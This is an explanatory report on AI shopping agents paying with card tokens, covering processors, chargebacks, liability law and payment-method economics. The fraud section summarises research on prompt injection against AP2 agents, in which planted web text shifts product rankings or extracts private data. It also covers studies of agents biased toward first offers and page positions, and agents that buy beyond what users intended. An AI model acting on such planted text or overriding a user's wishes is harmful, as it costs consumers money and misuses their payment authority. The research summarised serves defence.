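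A final amount above the approved one is harder to handle. If the total rises from $115 to $121, the processor can ask the issuer to approve another $6 where network rules allow it, or cancel the approval and request a new one for the full amount. But the buyer may have given the agent a limit of $120. The issuer might approve $121 even though the buyer hasn't agreed to spend that much, so the shop should ask the agent for a new approval or remove an item.

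It is unclear whether Mastercard checks a token's amount limit again at clearing. If it doesn't, a shop that got approval for $115 could submit a final charge of $121, and the limit would not stop it. Until Mastercard clarifies this, processors should block any final charge on an agent's purchase that exceeds the approved amount.

Vorniceanu reports that Mastercard also plans to authorize and clear payments at the same time. That would leave less opportunity for the amount to change. It could also require shops to refund mistaken orders that they could previously have canceled before any money moved.

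Whether a subscription works depends on the kind of token. If the agent signs the buyer up for new socks every month, the first payment has a code and the later ones are merchant-initiated. A single-use token, or one that expires after 30 days, could pay for the first pair and fail on the second. The ordinary checkout form has no field for these limits, so a shop that sells subscriptions should confirm with its processor that the token allows repeat charges before promising further deliveries.

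The processor also has to connect each later charge to the original purchase. Visa strongly recommends using its identifier for this with both tokens and card numbers, because it lets issuers tell subscriptions apart and check that the customer consented. Mastercard changed how it processes charges on tokens that consumers have deleted from a device wallet, effective October 16, 2026. The change covers both cardholder-initiated and merchant-initiated payments, but Marqeta doesn't specify whether a subscription keeps running after the token is deleted. Processors shouldn't assume the same treatment applies to an agent's token.

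Refunds are simple as long as the token still exists. The processor refunds the original transaction, and the network finds the account even if the bank has since replaced the card. If the consumer has deleted the token or the network has replaced it, the refund may fail, and the processor needs another way to find the current account. The shop shouldn't just send the money to whatever card the agent offers, because criminals also ask for refunds to a different card.

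Returns in a physical shop cause a smaller problem. The receipt may show the last four digits of the token, which don't match the card in the buyer's wallet. The shop can link the purchase to the card with a payment account reference, an identifier that stays the same for a card and all its tokens but can't be used to pay. To do this, the shop's returns system has to store the reference at the time of sale.

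Many large merchants automatically retry a payment through a second processor when the first is down. With an agent's token, the retry can fail even though the account is fine, because the first attempt may have used up the token's one-time code, called a cryptogram. The merchant can't get a new one itself, because only the token requestor can request a cryptogram, as Mastercard explained when it introduced card payments without security codes in India, and here the requestor is on the agent's side. The retry therefore has to begin with the agent. Similarly, if one processor requested the tokens that a merchant stores for its regular customers, another processor needs the first one's help to use them with a new cryptogram.

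### What the processors have done

Fiserv has made one of the most specific commitments. On December 22, 2025, Fiserv (2025) announced that it would be among the first major processors to use Mastercard's acceptance framework at scale. It is also connecting to Secure Card on File, Mastercard's service for stored cards, to request tokens for merchants. This is useful for cards a merchant keeps, but less so for a guest checkout where the agent brings its own token.

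According to PYMNTS's *Fiserv Integrates Mastercard Agent Pay Into Merchant Platform*, agents' payments would go through the authorization, settlement and reconciliation that Fiserv's merchants already use, including on its Clover system. Neither Fiserv nor Mastercard gave a rollout schedule or expected volumes. A month later, Fiserv (2026) was marketing a single connection to several agent protocols, which would let merchants keep their existing fraud systems. This is convenient, but fraud systems left unchanged are the most likely to misclassify agents.

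PayPal agreed in late 2025 to pilot the framework in its own wallet, using tokens and passkeys. PYMNTS's *Mastercard and PayPal Make Trust the Core of Agentic Commerce* reports that merchants would need no additional technical work. It is unclear whether the pilot has become a regular service.

| Processor | What it has done | Date | Status with Mastercard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiserv | Integration with the acceptance framework, and a role as token requestor | December 2025 | Announced |
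| PayPal | Use of the framework in its wallet | Late 2025 | Pilot |
| Stripe | Work with Mastercard on agents' payments | September 2025 | Announced |
| Checkout.com | Tokenization for Agent Pay, then support for Verifiable Intent | April 2025 and March 2026 | Announced |
| Worldpay | Work on Visa's protocol, then support for Verifiable Intent | October 2025 and March 2026 | Endorsement |
| Adyen | Feedback on Visa's protocol | October 2025 | No specific commitment |

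The evidence is weaker for the last four. Mastercard said it was working with Stripe, among other companies, to bring agents' payments to online merchants. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* reports that a Checkout.com executive praised Verifiable Intent when it launched, but this doesn't show that Checkout.com processes payments with it. PYMNTS's *Visa Introduces ‘Trusted Agent Protocol’ for AI Shopping* reports that Worldpay helped create Visa's protocol, while Visa lists Worldpay among a dozen companies that gave feedback, along with Adyen, Stripe, Checkout.com and Fiserv.

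None of this shows that any of the six routinely processes agentic tokens. They may all have handled some, since they could process a token in an ordinary form without announcing it.

Other processors are at an earlier stage. Global Payments, Nexi, Getnet and Network International are exploring links to Mastercard's Agent Connect, according to Pulse 2.0's *Mastercard Launches Agent Connect And Expands Agent Suite For Merchants*. IT Finanzmagazin's *Visa erweitert Agentic-Ready-Programm auf Acquirer und Zahlungsdienstleister* (2026) reported on November 19 that Visa plans to open its Agentic Ready program in Europe to merchants, acquirers and payment providers. Mastercard told Vorniceanu in the spring that it expected the first agent purchases through European merchants or acquirers in 2026, and broader adoption in two to three years.

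### A readiness checklist

Mastercard's test guide for merchants covers returns and dispute data as well as checkout. A processor or acquirer can build on it with these tests:

- Send a token and its one-time code through every connection, and confirm that the code reaches the network.
- Turn off $0 checks and automatic retries that would reuse a code.
- Split an order into two shipments, raise a final amount, run a second subscription charge, and refund an order after its token has gone.
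- Check that the shop receives a usable reason for each decline, and that a repeated submission doesn't charge the buyer twice.

An issuer needs a different set:

- Find out which data marks an agent's purchase, and make sure that the fraud model and the dispute staff both receive it.
- Send payments with the new field values through a test system, and look for automatic declines.
- Review declined agent purchases by hand for the first few months, and ask a sample of those customers whether they wanted the purchase.

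## Fraud, mistaken purchases and who bears the loss

An unwanted $280 charge from Tennis Warehouse may mean that a thief used the token, a web page or a seller misled the agent, the agent misread its instructions, or the cardholder is denying a purchase they authorized. The charge looks the same on the statement in each case, but the safeguards and the party who pays differ.

### A stolen or misused token

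Tokens protect best against simple theft, because a copied token is of little use without a fresh one-time code. Criminals therefore have more to gain from taking over a customer's account with the agent. The token and the agent's signature are then genuine, but the instructions come from someone other than the customer. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, a personal finance article from November 2026, quotes Aaron Painter, who runs the security company Nametag. He warns that shoppers prove who they are when they open an account and then never have to do it again.

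Checking the customer's identity at each purchase closes most of this gap. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13, 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, has users approve every purchase with a biometric check such as Face ID, according to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which sells dispute-handling software. A standing mandate has no such check, so a thief who gets into the account after the buyer has signed can have the agent buy anything within the limits until the mandate expires. None of AP2's ten types of limit appears to fix the delivery address, so the goods could go to the thief.

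According to a figure Mastercard cites, 78% of financial institutions expect agentic commerce to increase fraud significantly. Nobody has published a fraud rate for purchases by agents.

### An agent misled by a web page or a seller

Limits in a mandate stop some prompt injection attacks. If hidden text instructs the agent to pay a criminal's shop, the check on allowed payees blocks the payment. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, a spring 2026 analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, credits AP2's signed mandates with countering injected text that changes an order as the agent hands it over. That is right once the consumer has signed, but an attack that works earlier, while the agent is still choosing products, can get a genuine signature on the wrong purchase.

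Researchers testing AP2 in 2026 have concentrated on that earlier stage. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested the version of AP2 in which the user is present, with separate agents for the shopper, merchant, payment processor and credentials provider. Planted text could move a chosen product up the shopping agent's ranking or extract private data from the system. The user still approved the basket, but the attacker had influenced the options.

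*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, 2026) examines the newer version 0.2 of AP2, covering four kinds of attacker, eleven places where they could interfere and six goals they might have. No complete public deployment of AP2 existed to test, so Aviv built a testbed covering all five ways to set up the protocol. Five working demonstrations covered all eight threats rated high-risk, along with defenses against them. A purchase with valid signatures could still differ from what the user wanted if someone had manipulated the information the agent saw beforehand. The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but don't measure how often one would get past a commercial agent with its own filters. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) proposes a further defense for AP2 against the same family of attacks.

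A seller can influence an agent without hidden instructions. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents for consumers search, ask questions, negotiate and pay, and agents for businesses compete to sell to them. The researchers used synthetic shoppers and businesses so that they could calculate how good each purchase was for the shopper. Every model they tested strongly favored the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

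*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) studies a single agent in a mock online shop. The agent sees the page as a person would, and the researchers randomly vary things like a product's position, price and ratings between visits, so any change in what it buys must come from those changes. All the models favored the top row of the page, but they differed in which column they preferred. A racket could win or lose a sale depending on where the shop displays it and which company's agent is shopping. Both studies tested 2025 models, so the size of these biases has probably changed since. The payment safeguards would not catch them, because the purchase stays within every limit and the seller has broken no rule.

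Outright dishonest sellers are an easier case. If an approved shop sells a counterfeit racket, the purchase passes every automatic check, but the buyer can show that the racket doesn't match the listing, and the ordinary dispute process handles such claims well.

### An agent that misreads its instructions

Mastercard executives Reiskind, McWaters and Vale (2026), in *Inside agentic commerce*, imagine asking an agent for blue pants under $50 and getting teal trousers or, if the agent uses the British meaning of "pants", cerulean underwear. The law firm Goodwin gives a subtler example in its briefing *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), in which an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated preference but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The passenger never said that the connection had to be possible, because a human assistant would have known that.

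The obvious safeguard is for the agent to ask the user, but it is hard to know when it should. *Preference Is Not Permission* (October 2026) gives an agent a range of actions that move progressively closer to a purchase, from recommending a product to shortlisting it, adding it to a cart, going to checkout and buying it. The agent can also look for more information, ask a question or stop. Its instructions push it toward buying by stating that the user wants the purchase completed and doesn't want interruptions unless they are truly necessary. The researchers score only the action the agent picks.

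They also describe a control in which a cheaper model reads the shopper's stated concern and the product information, but not the standing instruction to buy. If that model finds too little support for the purchase, the agent has to ask for confirmation. This design seems sensible because the checker has no task to finish. But it can only check concerns the shopper has mentioned, so a buyer who never brought up grip size would still get the wrong racket. Frequent confirmation requests also defeat the purpose of delegating, and Goodwin concedes that reviewing the terms before each purchase would reduce risk but make the product less attractive.

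### A consumer who denies a purchase they authorized

Merchants call it friendly fraud when a cardholder disputes a legitimate charge, although the cardholder is often honestly confused. If an agent buys under an instruction its owner gave three weeks ago, the owner may not recognize the charge. Other owners will lie, and Suresh, in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, expects false claims that "my agent went rogue". She heads agentic commerce at Worldpay, now part of Global Payments, and writes from the merchants' side.

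The safeguard in a dispute is a signed record of what the consumer approved. If the consumer approved the final basket with a passkey, the merchant can show the items, the price and the time. If the consumer signed only limits, the record proves that the agent was allowed to buy something of this kind, but not that the consumer wanted this product. Neither record shows whether the phone was unlocked by its owner or by someone else in the household. Without any signed record, the dispute becomes a "coin flip", in Suresh's words, and issuers tend to side with the cardholder.

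### How a chargeback runs

1. The cardholder complains to the issuer, which files the claim under a reason code. "I never authorized this" is fraud (code 10.4 at Visa, 4837 at Mastercard). "This is the wrong item" is a consumer dispute (13.3 or 4853).
2. The issuer usually credits the cardholder for the time being and sends the chargeback through the network to the acquirer.
3. The acquirer takes the money back from the merchant and charges a fee.
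4. The merchant accepts the loss or sends evidence before a deadline.
5. The issuer reviews the evidence. If it is persuaded, the charge goes back on the cardholder's account.
6. If the two sides still disagree, they can ask the network to decide, and the loser typically pays a further fee.

Chargeflow says disputes over agents' purchases use the same reason codes as other card disputes. The same purchase can therefore be disputed as fraud or as a consumer dispute, depending on how the cardholder describes the problem, and the merchant needs different evidence for each.

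In an online sale, the merchant bears fraud losses by default. If the issuer has authenticated the cardholder, normally through 3-D Secure, the loss moves to the issuer, which is called a liability shift. Agents usually can't complete 3-D Secure, but Chargeflow thinks the issuer typically carries the fraud risk when a verified agent pays with an authenticated token through a network program. Suresh agrees that such payments follow the existing rules for tokens, but also writes that "No liability shift exists yet". These statements are consistent if she means that the networks haven't created a new shift for agents. A merchant shouldn't assume that a three-digit code in a checkout form counts as authentication, and should ask its acquirer.

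| Cause | Likely claim | Who bears the loss by default |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen token or hijacked account | Fraud | The issuer if the payment was properly authenticated, otherwise the merchant |
| Agent misled by planted text | Fraud or consumer dispute | Unsettled |
| Dishonest seller | Goods not as described | The seller, or its acquirer if the seller can't pay |
| Agent misread its instructions | Consumer dispute | The merchant, unless it can show that the order was right |
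| Consumer denies an authorized purchase | Fraud | The same as for theft, unless the merchant's evidence wins |

### What evidence a merchant can offer

Merchants usually answer a fraud claim by showing that the customer's own device was used to browse the shop and check out. When an agent makes the purchase, the device and internet address belong to the agent's operator, and there may be no browsing history.

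One of merchants' better tools for contesting disputes is Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0, which lets them match a disputed purchase with earlier purchases that the same cardholder didn't dispute, using data such as the device and internet address. Quartz reports that since April 2026 merchants can submit this evidence to banks through Visa's Order Insight service. Purchases by AI agents weaken the evidence, because a matching address proves very little if a thousand customers all shop through one company's servers.

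Other records can replace what is missing. For a fraud claim, the merchant needs the agent's identity, the token data and the consumer's consent. For a wrong-item claim, it needs the mandate, the product listing as it stood on the day, the order confirmation and proof of delivery. These are easy to mix up, but even a perfect passkey record does not refute a complaint about size. Mastercard tells retailers only that data on the consumer's intent "may be used to help" avoid or resolve disputes.

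Disputes cost merchants more than the refunds, because the networks penalize those with too many. If agents place a share *a* of a shop's orders, the overall dispute rate is

$$r = a\,d_{\text{agent}} + (1-a)\,d_{\text{other}}$$

In a hypothetical example from Chargeflow, customers dispute 6% of orders placed by agents and 0.6% of other orders. If agents place 10% of orders, the overall dispute rate is 1.14%. If they place 20%, it rises to 1.68%, above the 1.5% at which Visa's monitoring can begin in the United States and Europe. Visa's calculation also counts fraud reports and applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud and dispute records a month, so a small shop wouldn't trigger it. No public source gives an actual dispute rate for agents' orders, so a merchant that wants one has to tag those orders and count the disputes.

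### Does giving an agent a card count as authority under US law?

Regulation Z treats a credit card charge as unauthorized if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Apparent authority is authority that an outsider would reasonably infer from the cardholder's behavior. The cardholder is liable for at most $50 of unauthorized charges.

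Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a bank account. Its test is actual authority alone, which seems better for consumers, but it also excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. Telling the agent's operator may not be enough, so a consumer who removes an agent should also tell the bank. Liability is limited to $50 if the consumer reports promptly and $500 if not, but can be higher if they ignore a statement for 60 days. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the card networks' own "zero liability" rules often cover the rest. Those rules also apply only to unauthorized charges.

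Lawyers mostly agree that a consumer has probably authorized a purchase made by their agent, but they disagree on how settled this is. Goodwin considers the question largely settled between consumer and bank. In its view, someone who gives credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible for what follows, with narrow exceptions. FBT Gibbons sees a gap in Regulation E, whose drafters never considered a standing permission to buy things. If an agent told to replace a filter buys the wrong one at double the price, the consumer still probably authorized the payment. Chargeflow calls the question open because regulators haven't applied either definition to AI agents.

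If a cardholder lends a card to a friend who chooses badly, the purchase is still authorized. That analogy makes Goodwin's reading the more likely one for an agent's simple mistakes, but it is less convincing when a criminal has hijacked the agent. Official commentary on Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorized if someone got the card from the consumer by fraud. Here the agent got its token without fraud and someone deceived it later, and no regulator has said whether that makes the purchase unauthorized. Consumers could also argue that a token limited to $300 at one shop gives much less authority than a borrowed card.

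PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court ruled in September that the person who directs an agent to enter a password-protected website is the one responsible. The ruling concerns website access, not payments, but banks will probably cite its reasoning. Merchants should check how it affects the March 2026 decision in *Amazon v. Perplexity* before relying on that decision.

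Credit and debit cards differ most in how they treat mistaken purchases. Regulation Z lets a consumer dispute a credit card charge, even an authorized one, for goods they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The consumer has to write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. Regulation E, which covers debit cards, has no such rule, so a debit card user has to rely on the network's chargeback rules, which the network can change.

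This makes some popular advice questionable. Kiplinger passes on Painter's suggestion to give an agent its own checking account with a small balance. That caps the loss and addresses a concern in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) that a shopping task could give software access to more of a bank account than the purchase needs. But a credit card token with a tight limit also caps the loss, and it keeps the stronger legal right to contest a wrong item, which the checking account gives up.

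### The European rules

European law requires strong customer authentication for most online payments. The consumer has to confirm with two different kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and the confirmation has to be tied to the exact amount and payee. If an agent will choose the shop and the price later, neither is known while the consumer is present to confirm them. Suresh warns that the rules, as written, can block such a purchase.

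The exemption for merchant-initiated payments, such as subscription charges, doesn't fit agents' purchases well. As FBT Gibbons points out, an agent may pick a shop its owner has never dealt with, so there is no earlier transaction to refer to. Payment firms can use a 3-D Secure feature that requests authentication while the cardholder is away and links the request to an earlier approval, but it wasn't designed for consumers' shopping agents.

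If the issuer didn't require strong authentication, European consumers generally bear no loss from an unauthorized payment unless they acted fraudulently. This protection doesn't cover mistaken purchases that count as authorized.

In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on revised payment rules, made up of a third payment services directive and a new regulation, neither of which applies yet. Legal summaries focus on bank-transfer scams and outsourcing, so Chargeflow advises merchants not to expect the new rules to settle how card disputes over purchases by agents are handled.

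The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on November 11, 2026, would have consumers choose, when they first use an agent, whether to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet set conditions such as a maximum price, or none. If a merchant pays the agent's provider for proposing a deal, the provider would have to disclose that and get the consumer's confirmation. These rules respond to real doubts about agents. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that a group of global banks warned in September of safety risks in agentic commerce. The proposal doesn't allocate chargeback losses, and the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text. According to Chargeflow, a UK Treasury consultation on payments by agents closed on October 6, and the Treasury had not responded by mid-November.

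### What the networks' own rules cover

The October 24, 2026 edition of Visa's public rulebook requires a registered agent provider to check the cardholder's identity and consent, put an expiry date on instructions, buy only within the cardholder's criteria and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. Rule 4.1.23.10 makes the cardholder responsible for anything the provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment.

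That rule is strong, but it leaves more unsettled than it seems to. Visa added no dispute procedure and doesn't explain how an issuer should weigh the rule in a particular case. Network rules also can't take away a consumer's rights under Regulation Z. The section is in some tension with itself, since it requires the provider to stay within the cardholder's criteria but makes the cardholder responsible for "any" of the provider's actions. The rule will probably affect claims that a purchase was unauthorized much more than complaints about what arrived.

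Mastercard hasn't published a dispute rule or a liability shift specific to agent purchases. Its public processing rules didn't mention agents when FBT Gibbons reviewed them in the spring, and in November Chargeflow found no dispute treatment on the Agent Pay pages. In January, Reiskind and colleagues asked whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the consumer should pay for the underwear, and wrote that Mastercard was working out the answer with partners. Mastercard's specification for mandates lists ambiguous dispute liability as a risk to payment networks but excludes dispute resolution from its scope. An issuer handling a complaint about an Agent Pay purchase therefore has only the ordinary rules to apply.

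American Express has gone further for cardholders. In April it promised to protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error, if the agent is registered and has sent American Express the customer's authenticated intent. The company's announcement says this protection will come "in the future", and American Express' *The next generation of commerce* still lists the details as coming soon, although Kiplinger describes the protection as already in place. American Express hasn't said whether it will absorb the cost or pass it to the merchant. Because it often issues the cards itself, it can make such a promise more easily than Mastercard, which would need thousands of banks to agree.

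### The racket arrives in the wrong size

Suppose the buyer of the $280 order needs a small grip and the racket arrives with a large one. The two cans of balls are fine, so the dispute is over $264. An exchange is usually the best remedy. In the EU, she generally has 14 days to return goods bought online without giving a reason, so nobody has to work out whose mistake it was. Assume instead that she is in the United States, paid with a credit card, and the shop won't take the racket back.

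If she approved the final basket herself, the outcome depends largely on which grip size the signed basket lists. If it lists a small grip, the shop sent the wrong item, and her claim that the goods were not as described should succeed. If it lists a large grip, she agreed to buy the wrong racket, even though the agent suggested that size. The shop then has a strong case because it can produce the signed basket, its listing and proof of delivery.

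If she only set limits and the agent chose the racket two days later, the result depends on how the mandate dealt with size:

| What the mandate contains | What went wrong | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the product identifier of the small-grip racket | The shop accepted an item that should have failed its check | The shop loses |
| The words "small grip", as a description | Every automatic check passed | Uncertain |
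| Nothing about the grip | The agent guessed | The shop has the better case |

The uncertain case is likely to be common, because people describe what they want in words. A fraud claim would be weak, since the agent had permission to buy a racket there. If the buyer claims instead that the goods were not as described, the shop can answer that the racket matches its listing exactly, though her signed instructions asked for a small grip. Chargeflow expects merchants to show that an order matched both the listing and the mandate, and the shop fails that test. But this is a vendor's reading, not a network rule, and Mastercard's specification treats size as information only. The buyer probably has a slight advantage, because issuers tend to side with cardholders.

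A detailed mandate can count against the merchant that receives it. A shop that can see that the mandate specifies a small grip should check with the buyer before shipping a large one. Fourez notes that merchants can use Verifiable Intent to assess whether a more autonomous purchase needs another confirmation.

With a debit card, the buyer would have the same chargeback claim under network rules but not the backing of Regulation Z. Under American Express's promised protection, she might not need to argue about the listing. Nilson Report's *Amex to Protect Cardholders Against AI Agent Errors* (2026) lists the wrong size or color among the errors expected from autonomous agents.

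### Who should pay for an agent's mistake?

PYMNTS reports that an enforcement attorney from New York argued at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This is the position most favorable to consumers, and there is a good economic case for it, because the provider decides how the agent interprets a request and only the provider can correct that interpretation. But OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet state that OpenAI doesn't decide or fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it. Goodwin notes that following network rules won't protect a provider from a customer's claim that the agent exceeded its authority, although few people would sue over a $264 racket. Making providers pay for every mistake, however, would give customers a reason to claim the agent misunderstood them when they simply regret a purchase.

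Merchants object to paying for decisions made by software they neither built nor chose. Suresh wants rules under which no single party carries an undue burden. A large retailer with a direct deal can protect itself by contract, but Goodwin acknowledges that smaller merchants are less likely to have the leverage. Mastercard points to the signed record, which Fourez says lets merchants fulfill approved orders "confidently". The record should help a great deal when people deny approving a basket, but much less when the agent picked the product.

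Mastercard's case for cards rests partly on the dispute process. Miebach told analysts in July that Verifiable Intent lets a consumer challenge a purchase by saying "I never wanted to buy this", and that existing chargebacks can then resolve it, PYMNTS reported. But The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* summarizes one dispute specialist's argument that chargebacks assume a human decided to buy. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter article, adds that the process checks whether the cardholder authorized the payment, while the useful evidence is what the user asked for and why the agent chose what it did.

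Miebach is right that a cardholder can file such a complaint today and may well get the money back but, as the critics rightly say, nobody has decided who should bear the loss when the shop shipped what the agent ordered and the agent stayed within its limits. The process is imperfect but still helps the buyer. FBT Gibbons points out that the buyer would have had no right to a chargeback if the agent had paid in stablecoins through x402, a protocol from the crypto company Coinbase.

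## Deciding whether the agent should keep to the consumer's chosen card

Chargebacks gave the buyer of the wrong racket a good reason to have paid by card, but they don't settle whether an agent should always use the card its owner picked. Mastercard's case for that is scattered across the October statement and its executives' remarks. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Consumers choose their cards for reasons, such as miles, cash back or a spending limit.
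2. An agent should follow those choices when it buys for them.
3. Network tokens let an agent use a chosen card safely.
4. So agents should pay with tokenized versions of the cards consumers have chosen.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. If someone has chosen to pay from a PayPal balance or by bank transfer, following that choice means not using a card. To get from "follow the consumer's choice" to "use a card", Mastercard also has to assume that the consumer chose a card. That is often true in US online shopping today, but it depends on people's habits, which the critics expect agents to change.

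The safety of tokens is a good reason to give the agent a token instead of a raw card number. It is a weaker reason to prefer cards to other payment methods, because a bank or wallet company can also limit what an agent spends, and AP2's mandates aren't limited to cards.

### Is the saved card a considered choice?

Some people choose a card carefully, for example to save miles for a particular flight, while others pay with whichever card they typed into a browser years ago. The agent gets the same information in both cases, a saved card marked as the default.

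Keeping to the default card can cost the consumer money. Suppose the buyer of the $280 tennis order has a default card that pays 1.5% cash back and has forgotten about another that pays 5% at sports shops. The default would earn her $4.20 and the other card $14, so an agent that kept to the default would cost her $9.80.

She would also do badly with the default if she doesn't pay her credit card bill in full. At an interest rate of 22% a year, carrying $280 for one month costs about $5.13, which is more than the $4.20 in rewards. If she has the cash, a debit card is cheaper for her, and an agent with access to her credit card balance could point this out.

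Consumers have reasons for choosing a card that rewards calculators don't account for. A consumer may want to keep business costs off her personal statement, reach the spending target for a welcome bonus, or hide a birthday present from a husband who reads the joint account. An agent that switched cards to earn her an extra $3 could defeat any of these purposes. If the agent keeps to her default card, she also knows which statement to check.

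Keeping to a mediocre default card usually loses the consumer a few dollars, while an unexpected switch can cause trouble that takes an afternoon to sort out. This favors having the agent start with the default and suggest a better card when it finds one. PYMNTS reported that Mastercard expects agents to consider miles and rewards, so the company doesn't seem to object to such suggestions.

"Chosen" could also mean that the consumer chose a rule for selecting the card. Someone who tells an agent to use whichever of her cards earns the most rewards on each purchase has made a more considered choice than someone who never changed a default. Mastercard's position also makes sense on this reading, but the agent would then select the card for each purchase and may well select a Visa card.

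### The case for an agent without habits

Merchants want customers to use payment methods that cost the merchant less. Visa and Mastercard interchange in the United States came to $118.8 billion in 2025, according to a merchants' group cited in Radar Digital's *Visa and Mastercard back US$ 38 billion settlement*. A shop could share the savings by offering, say, 1% off for a bank transfer. But the customer would have to leave the checkout, open a banking app and approve the transfer to save $2.80 on a $280 purchase, and most people won't bother.

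An agent can quickly compare every discount with every reward, even on small orders. Discounts for paying without a credit card, which failed with people, could therefore work with agents, and that would give more shops a reason to offer them. As spending moved away from credit cards, issuers would collect less interchange and might cut rewards, making the cards even less attractive. This could happen even if consumers don't care how they pay, as long as they tell their agents to get the best deal.

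CitriniResearch's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026) turned a version of this idea into a story that moved share prices. It is an imaginary memo from June 2028, after AI has caused mass unemployment and a market crash, and payments are a small part of it. In the memo, agents shop in the background for most people by early 2027. They have already compared prices on everything else, so they look for ways to avoid the card fee of 2% to 3%. Most of them switch to stablecoins, where a payment costs a fraction of a cent. Mastercard then reports that growth in purchases on its cards has slowed from 5.9% to 3.4% in one quarter, and its shares fall 9% the next day.

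Bloomberg Law's *Stablecoin Firms Bet Big on AI Agent Payments That Barely Exist* (2026) reports that real shares in Visa, Mastercard and American Express also fell after the memo came out, by as much as 5% in one session, although the selloff faded. Stablecoin firms were betting heavily on AI agent payments that March, even though such payments barely existed.

CitriniResearch calls its memo "a scenario, not a prediction" and gives no probability for it, so it isn't evidence that any of this will happen. Mastercard's real results show no sign of it so far. They don't refute it either, because the imagined slowdown arrives in results published in April 2027. (The memo also has shares in Discover falling in 2027, though Capital One had bought the company in May 2025. That slip doesn't affect the argument.)

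The memo's weak point is its claim that agents would drop cards to save their users money. The merchant pays interchange, so an agent that avoids the fee saves its user money only if the merchant lowers the price. The memo is more convincing about software paying other software, where there may be no shopper collecting rewards. In its account, fees became a target especially once agents began trading with each other.

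### A $280 order paid four ways

The fees a shop pays on card sales, which merchants call swipe fees, give a rough idea of how much it could offer a customer for switching. US credit card swipe fees averaged 2.36% in 2025, according to figures from the Merchants Payments Coalition in PaymentsJournal's *The Visa and Mastercard Merchant Settlement Is Back on the Table*. The coalition lobbies for lower fees. The average covers many kinds of cards and shops, so a premium card used online may well cost the shop more.

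The other figures in this comparison are assumptions:

- The credit card pays 1.5% cash back, and the buyer pays her bill in full.
- The debit card comes from a large US bank and earns no rewards. Its interchange is at the federal cap of 21 cents plus 0.05% of the sale, with 1 cent more for fraud prevention.
- The shop's processor charges 50 cents on top for either card.
- A bank transfer costs the shop 0.8% in total and a stablecoin payment 1.5%. Stripe has advertised both prices to US merchants, but a large shop could negotiate.

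| Method | Shop pays | Shop keeps | Buyer pays, after rewards | Who gains from the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards credit card | $7.11 | $272.89 | $275.80 | Mostly the issuer, which passes $4.20 to the buyer |
| Regulated debit card | $0.86 | $279.14 | $280.00 | The issuer gets 36 cents and the processor the rest |
| Bank transfer | $2.24 | $277.76 | $280.00 | The payment company that arranges the transfer |
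| Stablecoin | $4.20 | $275.80 | $280.00 | The processor |

If the shop charges everyone $280, the buyer does best with the credit card, which is the worst payment method for the shop. An agent working only for her would pick whichever of her cards pays the most in rewards, and cards with generous rewards tend to cost merchants more. Well-informed agents could therefore raise merchants' card costs, the opposite of what CitriniResearch describes.

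At these prices, the cheapest method for the shop is also a card, since a regulated debit payment costs less than half as much as a bank transfer. An agent trying to avoid high fees could therefore still pay by card.

CitriniResearch's fraction of a cent is what it can cost to record a stablecoin transfer on a blockchain, while the 1.5% pays a processor to accept the coins and deliver dollars to the shop. A shop that takes coins into its own wallet avoids most of the 1.5% charge, but must then handle the conversion, refunds and bookkeeping itself.

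A switch can benefit both sides only if the shop's saving is larger than what the buyer gives up:

$$F_{\text{card}}-F_{\text{other}} > R+V$$

Here *F* is the shop's cost for each method, *R* is the buyer's lost reward, and *V* is what the card's other benefits are worth to her. The left side is the largest discount the shop can offer without losing money. Leaving *V* out for the moment:

| Switch from the credit card to | Shop saves | Buyer loses in rewards | Left to share |
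|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated debit card | $6.25 | $4.20 | $2.05 |
| Bank transfer | $4.87 | $4.20 | $0.67 |
| Stablecoin through a processor | $2.91 | $4.20 | Nothing (short by $1.29) |
| Stablecoin to the shop's own wallet | About $7.10 | $4.20 | About $2.90 |

The credit card's other benefits offset much of the remaining saving. The buyer keeps her $280 for perhaps 40 days before the bill is due, which is worth about 92 cents if her savings earn 3%, more than the 67 cents available from a bank transfer. With the debit card, $1.13 remains, but she would give up the stronger dispute rights that Regulation Z gives credit card users. That looks like a bad trade for a $280 racket from a shop she hasn't used before.

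The result depends on the buyer. If her card pays 2%, she needs another $1.40 to switch, and the bank transfer is no longer worthwhile even before counting the card's other benefits. If her card pays nothing, or she carries a balance, the shop can persuade her to switch with a small discount. So the customers most likely to leave credit cards are those who get the least from them, and their agents would be right to suggest switching.

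Less money is at stake outside the United States. The European Union, for example, caps interchange on most consumer cards at 0.2% for debit and 0.3% for credit. The credit cap comes to 84 cents on an order of this size. A European shop therefore saves little when a customer switches cards, and issuers have less money for rewards. Mastercard's case there depends more on protection and on how many shops take its cards.

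### How the card networks answer

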